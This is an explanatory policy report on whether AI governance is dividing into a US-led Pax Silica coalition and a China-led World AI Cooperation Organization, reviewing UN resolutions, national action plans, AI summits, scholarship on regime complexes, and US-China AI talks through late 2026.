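# Is global AI governance splitting into rival US-led and China-led blocs?

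## How the American and Chinese approaches took shape

AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Much of it is national law, and no single organisation is in charge internationally. Since 2023 the United States and China have each promoted their own rules, institutions and technology to other countries, and by 2026 each led a coalition to support that effort. The United States leads Pax Silica, which began in December 2025 and aims to secure supply chains for chips, minerals and AI infrastructure. China leads the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body in Shanghai that 29 countries agreed to found in July 2026. By August it had 38 members, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). Analysts disagree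 about whether these efforts are splitting the world into rival blocs.

The answer matters most to the countries that both powers are courting. *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions* (Mbachu, 2026) describes a US-sponsored centre in Burkina Faso that teaches young people digital skills built around American technology, and an institute in Suzhou, in eastern China, that teaches trainees from Indonesia and Laos industrial automation along with the Chinese perspective on AI. If blocs are forming, a government that accepts one kind of help will eventually lose access to the other. Companies that sell on both sides would have to pass two sets of safety tests, and a warning about a dangerous model might never reach the other side. If blocs are not forming, the same government can send trainees to both places, join both organisations and run Chinese models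 on American chips. Its problems would then be more mundane, such as duplicate meetings, conflicting rules and gaps that nobody is responsible for filling.

A bloc here means a group of states that follows one leading power's rules or technology and is closed, in practice, to members of the rival group. A coalition with an obvious leader is not a bloc if the rival group's members can join it.

The competing description is a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern the same subject with none in charge of the others. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the term to AI and contrasted AI with trade, which is centred on the World Trade Organization. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a qualified case for such an arrangement, arguing that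 different bodies can take on different jobs, small groups can act when large ones cannot, and work can start before anyone ratifies a treaty. The same paper warns that dissatisfied states can turn to a friendlier forum or build a new one to undermine the old, and it treats cyberspace as a case where discord among major powers led to extreme fragmentation. A regime complex can therefore move towards blocs. Much depends on interoperability, the ability of different rules to work together. Two countries can have quite different AI laws without being divided in any way that matters, provided regulators in each accept safety tests done in the other.

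### The Western-led bodies

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, agreed its Principles on AI in 2019. A year later, a group of mostly advanced economies launched the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which mainly produced research reports. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, closely read these bodies' founding texts and found that GPAI's members defined it by human rights and shared democratic values. By joining, a country in effect declared that it held those values.

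In autumn 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, added the Hiroshima Process, a set of guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct. Unlike the earlier texts, it is addressed to the organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems.

On 21 November 2024, ten AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, met in San Francisco to form an international network. They came from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a founding member. In their mission statement, which the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reproduces, the institutes committed to work on research, common testing practices (including joint tests), shared ways of interpreting the results, and bringing in countries at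 all levels of development. The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the launch, and the United States became the network's first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024).

The network outlived the administration that launched it but dropped "Safety" from its name. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced. Its membership had not changed when it met again in Seoul in the summer of 2026 and completed its first guidance on best practice, which builds on a document from the US standards agency NIST. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)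 describes the guidance, which covers how to choose benchmarks, make two evaluations comparable and draw out what a model can really do. The guidance is a practical form of interoperability among the network's ten members, which do not include China.

President Joe Biden's administration thus worked mainly through allies and like-minded states but also kept a channel to Beijing. In April 2025, Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* noted that the new Trump administration had not yet indicated whether it would continue the AI dialogues with China. Contact under Biden produced its clearest result at the United Nations.

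### China's 2023 initiative and the two UN resolutions

President Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum for the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Within days, China's ambassador sent it to the UN Secretary-General, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). The official text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), is short and states only principles.

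Early in the text, China calls for respect for sovereignty. Those who supply AI products abroad should obey local law, and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or meddle in another state's "internal affairs, social systems and social order". Since China's own rules forbid chatbots to produce content that subverts state power, the principle protects Chinese censorship as well as other countries' independence. China also says that every country, whatever its size or social system, has an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct others, along with technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The text names no country, but American limits on chip sales are the obvious target. On safety, China calls for testing according to levels of risk and for AI that always stays under human control. It also supports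 discussions within the UN framework on a new international institution to govern AI.

Five months later, the United States brought its own text to the UN. The draft of the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), dated 11 March, lists 55 sponsors, including the United States, Brazil, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not China. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote ten days later as resolution 78/265. DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) reports that by then it had 123 co-sponsors besides the United States, including China. The sponsors asked states to respect human rights throughout the life of an AI system and to stop using systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. They also wanted "internationally interoperable safeguards, practices and standards",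 expressly to prevent governance from fragmenting. The resolution also covers help for developing countries at length.

China's own resolution is entirely about capacity-building, meaning the skills, infrastructure and money that countries need to use AI and to govern it. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 1 July as resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). It reaffirms the American resolution, repeats its phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", and calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". It had over 140 sponsors, and Razdan, in *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly*, counted the United States among them. China had also co-sponsored the American resolution.

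Both resolutions passed by consensus in the 193-member UN General Assembly, but neither is binding and both leave out military uses. Shared wording can also hide disagreement. Guey and colleagues cite a 2019 review of 84 ethics guidelines, in which Jobin and colleagues found apparent agreement on a few principles but wide disagreement over what they meant. China's resolution shows a similar gap. It gives the UN a "central and coordinating role" in development cooperation, while Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, wanted the UN to have a central role in AI governance itself. The narrower wording was probably easier for the United States to sponsor.

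Fu thanked the Americans and called the two texts complementary. But on the same day, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, he attacked a proposed US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing, warning that it would "divide the world" in standards and rules.

### The two action plans of July 2025

A year later the two governments published national plans three days apart. The American one, *America's AI Action Plan*, came first, on 23 July 2025. Its premise is rivalry, and the White House's summary opens by declaring the country "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Two of the plan's three pillars are domestic, and the third, on diplomacy and security, is the most relevant to global governance.

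The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) proposes selling the full American AI stack, from chips and models to applications and technical standards, to any country "willing to join America's AI alliance". The Commerce Department would collect proposals for complete packages from groups of companies and choose among them. The State Department, the Export-Import Bank, the Development Finance Corporation and other agencies would then help close deals that meet American security requirements and standards. The rationale is that a country that cannot buy American AI will buy from a rival and come to depend on it. An executive order on exporting the stack accompanied the plan, according to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*.

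The second element is the administration's complaint that too many efforts by international bodies have promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or have come under the influence of Chinese companies seeking to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The plan's list of bodies with AI proposals includes the UN and its telecommunications agency, as well as the OECD and the G7, which host the Western track. The plan calls for the US to argue harder within these bodies and does not instruct it to leave any of them.

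The plan also covers export controls, which limit the sale of listed goods abroad. The administration wants to use features that verify an advanced chip's location, to watch for chips diverted through third countries, and to extend controls from whole chipmaking machines to their sub-systems. It wants allies to adopt matching controls and "not backfill", meaning not sell what American firms may not. If allies do backfill, the plan proposes secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* found the plan's tone towards partners somewhat antagonistic, with most of them cast as potential customers or as obstacles to bring into line.

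Donald Trump had already rescinded Biden's main executive order on AI, from October 2023, and the plan directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risk. Domestic policy changed less than the rhetoric suggests, because Biden had relied largely on voluntary commitments from companies and his order mostly told agencies to write assessments and recommendations. Under the plan, the US safety institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will still evaluate leading models for cyber and weapons risks. It will also study Chinese models for censorship and for alignment with Communist Party talking points. Policy toward other countries changed more, since the 2025 plan asks partners to buy American systems and enforce American controls, whereas Biden's coalitions had formed around principles and safety science.

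China released its plan on 26 July at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Premier Li Qiang also announced WAICO. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) has thirteen points, which keep the principles of 2023, including respect for national sovereignty, and add a work programme. Most of the plan covers development: data centres and computing power for the Global South, shared datasets, joint laboratories, open-source communities, and training. On safety, China proposes regular risk assessment, rules graded by type and level of risk, ways to trace AI services, and sharing information on threats. It also wants "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", so that a test in one country would count in another. This proposal bears directly on whether blocs form, and it is close to what the United States had asked for in its UN resolution.

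China's plan treats the UN as "the main channel" and backs two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. It relies on established organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization for technical standards. Just Security observed that China avoided naming the United States or any other country. The plan is much vaguer than the American one. The US plan assigns nearly every action to a department, while most of China's points begin with some version of "we need to", and none has a budget or a deadline.

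### The two tracks side by side

Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to measure the contrast. They coded fifteen AI governance bodies and texts from public documents, scoring the emphasis on each principle as 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined the scores into one index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative score means that rights and safety dominate. Breadth runs from 0 for a closed club to 1 for universal membership.

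| Body or text | Who may join | Orientation | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima Process | States with shared values | −1.5 | 0.30 |
| OECD AI Principles | States with the capability | −1.0 | 0.50 |
| GPAI | States with shared values | −1.0 | 0.50 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | States with shared values | −1.0 | 0.25 |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | Any state | 0.0 | 1.00 |
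| China's 2023 Initiative | Any state | +1.5 | 1.00 |

The pattern is plausible, but the measure is rough. The index has three terms on one side and two on the other, so its possible range, from −2 to +3, is skewed towards the Chinese end. The coding also relies on how institutions describe themselves. The "shared values" label fits the safety institutes poorly, since their mission statement does not mention democracy or political values.

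The bigger difficulty is that the left-hand end of the scale describes institutions the United States helped build before 2025, when its approach centred on rights and safety. The American offer is now mainly about markets and secure supply, while China still focuses on access and development, as it did in 2023.

The entry rules have also changed. The export programme is open to any country willing to join the American alliance and meet its security terms, with no stated test of democratic values. China's stated requirement is even looser, since a state need only be sovereign.

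The United States and China have moved apart on the UN since 2024. The United States now regards the UN with suspicion, as one forum among many, and prefers to build controls on the AI stack with smaller groups of states. China calls the UN the main channel. In 2023 China supported talks on an AI institution within the UN framework. The institution it announced in 2025 was to have its headquarters in Shanghai.

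## The case that two blocs are forming

In 2025 the US and China each issued their own AI action plan. By August 2026 each was leading a group of countries. The US-led Pax Silica had at least 24 signatories and the China-led WAICO had 38, and Reuters knew of only one country, Kazakhstan, that had signed both. Two lists of those lengths picked at random from the UN's 193 members would share four or five countries on average. Some separation would have appeared without any pressure, because Pax Silica leans towards rich countries and WAICO towards poor ones. But American officials are now adding pressure by arguing that a country should not belong to both, and that kind of exclusivity distinguishes a bloc from an ordinary coalition.

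### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Statement

The US State Department coordinates Pax Silica. Governments join by signing the Pax Silica Declaration, a non-binding text from December 2025 that encourages partnership on the "strategic stacks" of the technology supply chain. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten new partners signed around the second summit, held in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The new partners were Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement, and more than a dozen other countries took part as affiliates. By November there were 27 signatories.

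The membership is best explained by each country's place in a supply chain. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, South Korea makes memory chips, Chile and Argentina mine lithium, Kazakhstan has critical minerals, and Panama has the canal. Shared democracy explains the membership much less well, because the United Arab Emirates and Qatar also belong.

Members get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, and Washington wants them to run joint projects, coordinate their export controls and rely less on adversaries for minerals, chips and models. The funding so far is modest, at most $150 million. On 1 July the State Department invited bids for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each. It is drawing on the Pax Fund, which holds money repurposed from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. The winners will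 build a platform to speed up shipments of chips, AI infrastructure and critical minerals by checking their credentials and origin. Panama's ports and customs authorities will try it first, and if the pilot works the department will extend it to other members.

This platform, which nobody has built yet, may be the part of Pax Silica that could do the most to create a bloc. If members' goods clear customs faster because a shared system has verified them, outsiders' goods are at a disadvantage that grows with every port that joins.

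The June summit also produced the AI Opportunity Statement, which the United States and 34 other countries signed. It commits them to little beyond a pro-growth approach to AI. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes signing as a symbolic agreement with the United States on a "common purpose" and a "shared vision". A country can sign the statement without joining Pax Silica.

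### The State Department's letter

On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported that it had seen a draft State Department letter addressed to the signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The drafters urged governments to "choose deliberately" on AI and warned that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". They wrote that a signature on the Pax Silica Declaration "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The drafters did not name China, but Reuters reported that the United States hopes making countries choose will deprive China of resources in the race to build the most sophisticated AI (published in The Jerusalem Post as *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*).

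Accounts differ on whether the letter was sent. Stanciuc describes the 35 countries as "now receiving the letter", and according to some headlines the United States is telling countries to choose. All of this coverage rests on one Reuters report, which described only an undated draft. Reuters could not determine when the State Department meant to send it or whether the wording would change first. The department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". No later account confirms that anyone received the letter, so it is best treated as a draft.

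The policy behind it, however, is no longer known only from a leak. By October the State Department had said publicly that it would not count a country as a trusted partner if that country was "substantively engaging in initiatives that advance a competing vision" of AI. The Associated Press reported this in Fortune's *As the US and China divide the world into AI blocs* (2026).

The draft ruled out membership of a rival body, which is easy to check. The public version instead rules out substantive engagement, a term the department has not defined. A country that signed the WAICO agreement and then did nothing might pass, while one that never signed but ran a large training programme with Beijing might fail. The vaguer wording lets Washington overlook awkward cases. The obvious one is Kazakhstan, which was still on Pax Silica's list in November.

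### The World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO is a more conventional institution than Pax Silica because it rests on a formal agreement that governments sign and then approve at home. The 29 founders signed on 16 July 2026, the day before the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the organisation's aims as promoting international cooperation and global governance on AI, and steering the technology in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The agreement also commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

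The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Asian founders include Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan. The next day, President Xi told the conference that China was answering "the call of the Global South", according to Daily News' *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

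Eight more countries signed at the end of July. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists them as Dominica, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Viet Nam, Georgia and Tanzania. One more had signed by August.

Very little is public about how WAICO will work. No budget or voting rules seem to have been published, so it is unclear who will pay, whether members will have equal votes, and whether China will have a veto. These details would show whether China controls WAICO or whether Brazil and Indonesia could outvote China.

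China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). China was the first of the 38 signatories to approve it. Four days later, WAICO was still preparing to become fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*.

China does not ask WAICO's members to stay out of Pax Silica. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the Associated Press that Beijing has to court third countries to build a coalition, while Washington already has a strong network of allies. Washington is therefore better placed to make an exclusive offer.

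Blocs could form even if China keeps welcoming other countries, because exclusion by one side is enough. If the United States removes countries that join WAICO from Pax Silica, every Pax Silica member has to choose between the two. Experts cited in Fortune think the period in which countries can choose freely between the two powers may be ending.

### A map of fifteen institutions

The most systematic evidence for a split comes from Guey and colleagues. They finished their study in June 2026, a month before WAICO's founders signed, so they scored WAICO based on China's stated plans. Their index is positive when sovereignty, development and openness outweigh rights and safety. WAICO scores +2.0, while the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, is at the other end with −2.0.

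Guey and colleagues then plotted these scores against how widely each body opens its membership. Only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative fell in the corner for bodies that admit any state and put sovereignty and development first. The AI statement from BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China, also scores +2.0, but BRICS is not open to every state. The African Union's strategy scores +1.5, but the union admits only African states. Guey and colleagues conclude that a second pole is forming in AI governance and that WAICO would be the first standing organisation to anchor it.

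WAICO is less isolated in its corner than it looks. The recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, is open to every state and scores +1.0 in the same table. The researchers describe UNESCO as near the centre, yet they put the OECD principles and GPAI, which score −1.0, in the Western cluster. Applying the Western cluster's cut-off to both sides would place UNESCO in the same corner as WAICO.

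A deeper problem is that the formula subtracts safety from development. A body that worked hard on both would score near the middle, as would one that did neither. The UN's score of 0.0 reflects a development agenda combined with a grounding in human rights, which is closer to combining the two poles than to being neutral. An index built this way will tend to show two sides whether or not governments see a conflict between safety and development.

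The scores are also uncertain. The researchers acknowledge that they did not formally test whether independent coders would agree, and that they compared an announcement about WAICO with negotiated legal texts for several other bodies. Pax Silica is not among the fifteen cases, so the map supports the idea of a division over what AI governance is for, but it is not direct evidence of a US-led bloc.

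To their credit, Guey and colleagues wrote down three predictions that anyone could check once WAICO had members:

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Members will mostly be developing countries largely absent from Western-led bodies | Correct: 22 of the 29 founders are African countries or Asian countries other than China, and none is Western |
| WAICO will set no values-based or political condition for joining | Correct as far as anyone can tell from China's summary of the agreement |
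| WAICO and GPAI will share few members | Mostly correct, but Brazil and Serbia belong to both |

The third prediction is the most relevant to blocs. Two countries that had endorsed GPAI's democratic values helped found China's organisation. Two is still "little overlap", although the researchers set no threshold. Brazil is the harder of the two to dismiss because it is the largest economy in Latin America. Its government evidently thought it could declare democratic values in one body and still join the other.

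In the study, Guey and colleagues also describe WAICO in milder terms than the phrase "second pole" suggests. They considered whether it would compete with the Western clubs, complement the UN or coordinate the Global South, and thought the evidence best fitted the last. They expect developing countries to use it to agree on a common position before taking it to larger forums. Trade unions and parliamentary parties have similar caucuses, which aren't usually called blocs in the Cold War sense.

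### The argument over racing China

Most people who want a bloc believe that the first country to build very powerful AI will gain a large and perhaps lasting military and economic advantage. President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins". The idea is older than his administration and has support in both parties. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. Jacob Helberg, then one of the commissioners, now leads Pax Silica at the State Department.

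If the United States aims to lead China in AI, exclusive partnerships follow fairly naturally. No country makes advanced chips alone, so the United States needs its partners' help to keep them from China. A partner that supplies minerals or machines to both sides weakens the restrictions, which is why the United States, in its 2025 plan, told allies not to sell China what American firms may not.

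Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has made the most developed case for a lead held by democracies. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly and block or delay adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would then share AI's benefits with a widening group of countries in return for their support, until holding out made little sense. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) added the safety argument that slowing autocracies down by a few years would give democracies time they could use to build powerful AI more carefully. Pax Silica uses similar methods, but it does not require members to be democracies, and the State Department has not promised to use any lead to develop AI more cautiously.

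Many safety researchers think that racing makes both sides less safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes the basic mechanism with a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, and the fastest team wins, but the less careful the winner was, the greater the chance of a disaster that hits everybody. In the model, the danger rises when the teams dislike the idea of a rival winning, and it can also rise when they know how close the others are. Exclusive coalitions plausibly increase that dislike.

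In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the main reason given for racing to build powerful AI is also a reason not to race. If such AI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, a country that sees itself losing has strong reason to sabotage or attack the leader before it finishes, and the leader has strong reason to cut corners. Racing therefore becomes a worse strategy as the stakes rise. They conclude that both governments would do better with verified restraint, provided each can trust the other to keep to it.

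The disagreement depends largely on the size of the lead. In the 2013 model, a team that is far ahead has room to be careful, which is Amodei's point, while teams that are nearly level do not. Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have made rapid gains on the closed American systems, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. That shrinks the lead and strengthens the safety researchers' worry. Supporters of controls can reply that the gap would be even smaller without controls. But anyone who defends a bloc on safety grounds still needs to explain how long a lead it would provide and who would make the leader slow down.

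### What the two coalitions offer

The obvious objection is that neither coalition does much yet. The Forum for Cooperation on AI discussed both on 23 July 2026, a week after the WAICO signing, in a dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarised for Brookings without naming the speakers. Speakers described WAICO as more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments, and noted that it had few high-level signatories, no Western participants and few African ones. One speaker also suggested that China builds capacity abroad more through open model releases than through diplomacy.

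Part of this criticism looks unfair. Ten of the 29 founders are African, and deputy prime ministers signed for Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan. The point about seniority applies more to the later signatories, since six of the eight that joined at the end of July sent an ambassador or a chargé d'affaires. The complaint about commitments remains fair, because four months later the organisation was still preparing to operate.

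Participants also criticized Pax Silica. Several asked what it had to offer, since it had no public framework or roadmap, and they thought its funding was small for its ambitions, though they expected more CHIPS Act money to follow. After the US government put a hold on the release of Fable 5, an advanced model from Anthropic, many signatories wanted reassurance that joining an American coalition would guarantee them access to American AI. In August the State Department drafted a letter asking some of the same governments to give up membership in a rival group, and it still had not published a list of what they would get in return.

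## The case that governance still overlaps

More than a hundred international institutions dealt with AI before Pax Silica and WAICO were created. The United States and China both take part in many of those institutions, and in September 2026 they also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. On this view, the two coalitions have added to the existing institutions, and neither country has left the ones they share.

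### What the scholarship supports

Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg made the broadest count of institutions, coding more than a hundred for *The Emerging Regime Complex for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to Guey and colleagues' summary of the results, the field has no hierarchy, is concentrated in Europe and has only a weak division of labour.

These data predate WAICO, which China announced in July 2025. *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, a related paper by Geith, tracks the field from 2015 to 2024. The count therefore describes the field that the coalitions entered, not their effect on it. A world of two blocs could also lack a central authority and duplicate a lot of work. Overlapping membership distinguishes a regime complex from such a world, and *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) includes it in its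 definition.

Cihon and colleagues drew lessons for AI from the history of trade, environmental and other agreements. Fragmentation causes problems because nobody is in a position to settle contradictions between agreements. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took almost three decades to correct this. Fragmentation also means more meetings, and poorer countries have the least money and the fewest experts to spare for them.

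A single central body would have different problems. It would be slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree a 26% cut in tariffs, while the 125 parties to the Uruguay Round took 91 months to agree a 38% cut. If the central body failed, no other body would be in place to take over, and if it survived but worked badly, it could block better efforts.

Cihon and colleagues argued that a central body usually has to weaken its rules to attract the most powerful states, whereas separate agreements let a state join the parts it can accept. They thought the states leading in AI might be the most averse to global rules, and they expected fragmentation to persist for now. They left open whether the separate arrangements would organise themselves or prove inadequate.

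Another view is that the rules are splitting into many pieces rather than two blocs. CFR's *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* says the EU, China, American states and dozens of other countries are writing incompatible rules. It expects governance to emerge where people use AI, in banks, drug laboratories and city governments. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) likewise identifies four main actors: the United States, China, the EU and the "middle powers".

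The EU does not fit neatly into a two-bloc division. It joined the US-led Pax Silica in June 2026 but still has its own AI Act, although it has delayed the obligations on high-risk systems by 16 months. The US federal government prefers voluntary arrangements, while California has its own law on reporting AI incidents. A company that sells in San Francisco, Brussels and Shanghai already faces three sets of rules, two of them from within the supposed US-led bloc. These differences are bad for interoperability, but they are a different problem from a split into rival blocs.

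### Four summits and who signed

Britain started a series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. They are a useful test because governments had to decide at each one whether to sign a text.

| Summit | Main text | Signatories | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial statement | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
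| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries | Did not sign | Signed |
| Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | More than 80 countries | Signed | Signed |

The United States and China have each stayed out of a summit statement once, but they have not moved steadily apart. At the Seoul summit, China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign their statement. The Chinese company Zhipu AI nevertheless signed the summit's safety commitments for developers, alongside OpenAI and Google. A smaller group of ten countries and the EU, which did not include China, also issued a leaders' declaration at the summit.

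The Paris summit is the hardest to reconcile with the idea of rival blocs. Vice President JD Vance used it to warn against excessive regulation and partnerships with authoritarian governments, but most of America's closest allies, including France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Canada, still signed the same text as China. The United States and Britain did not sign.

A year later, Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, told the Delhi summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI, but the United States then signed the summit's declaration.

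It could do so partly because there was less to object to. At Bletchley, governments had focused on the dangers of the most advanced models, including possible catastrophic harm. The Delhi text is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, and its commitments are voluntary. The number of signatories roughly tripled as the content became less substantive, which is the trade-off between breadth and depth that Cihon and colleagues described.

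### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a panel of 40 scientists to assess the evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue where governments discuss what to do about it. The United States let the resolution through, but it voted against the panel's proposed members in February 2026, and its delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay cast the other no vote, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China voted in favour, as did American allies in Europe and Asia.

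The vote is stronger evidence that the United States is isolating itself than that it leads a bloc. Despite the dispute, American scientists sit on the panel, which has two members from the United States and two from China. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, ten days before WAICO's founders signed their agreement in Shanghai. According to Tanner and colleagues, it was the first international AI forum to bring all 193 UN member states together with companies, researchers and civil society. The United States took part, though only at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty.

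In its first report, presented in Geneva, the panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. A global agreement that left out either country would therefore miss a large share of this computing power, and one that left out both would cover very little of it. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

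The consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The clearest split was between governments and everyone else, which is some evidence against a divide between a West concerned with safety and a China-led side concerned with development. The evidence is weak, though, because most governments represent developing countries, so their ranking as a group shows little about what Washington or Beijing wanted.

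Participants in the forum that Tanner and colleagues summarised disagreed about the meeting. Several were fairly positive, and more than one saw it as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. The arrangement is also fragile because the Dialogue is authorised to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027, although the panel has a three-year mandate.

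### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. In their separate accounts, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this point in their written accounts, which makes it their firmest agreement on military AI.

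The Trump administration eventually resumed the contacts. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Fudan University (2026) published a commentary arguing that the visit had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. The commentary comes from a leading Chinese university and is openly optimistic, but the events of September partly support it.

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, and that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. *The U.S. and China are quietly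 talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts the talks with Trump's public rejection of AI guardrails at the time.

Beijing accepted within the week, during Xi's state visit to Washington. China's official list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November. Both governments announced the channel and faster work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, but analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

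The written commitment contains little detail. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, as late as 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Such a channel depends mainly on these details. If neither side has defined a serious incident, each can decide afterwards that an event did not qualify.

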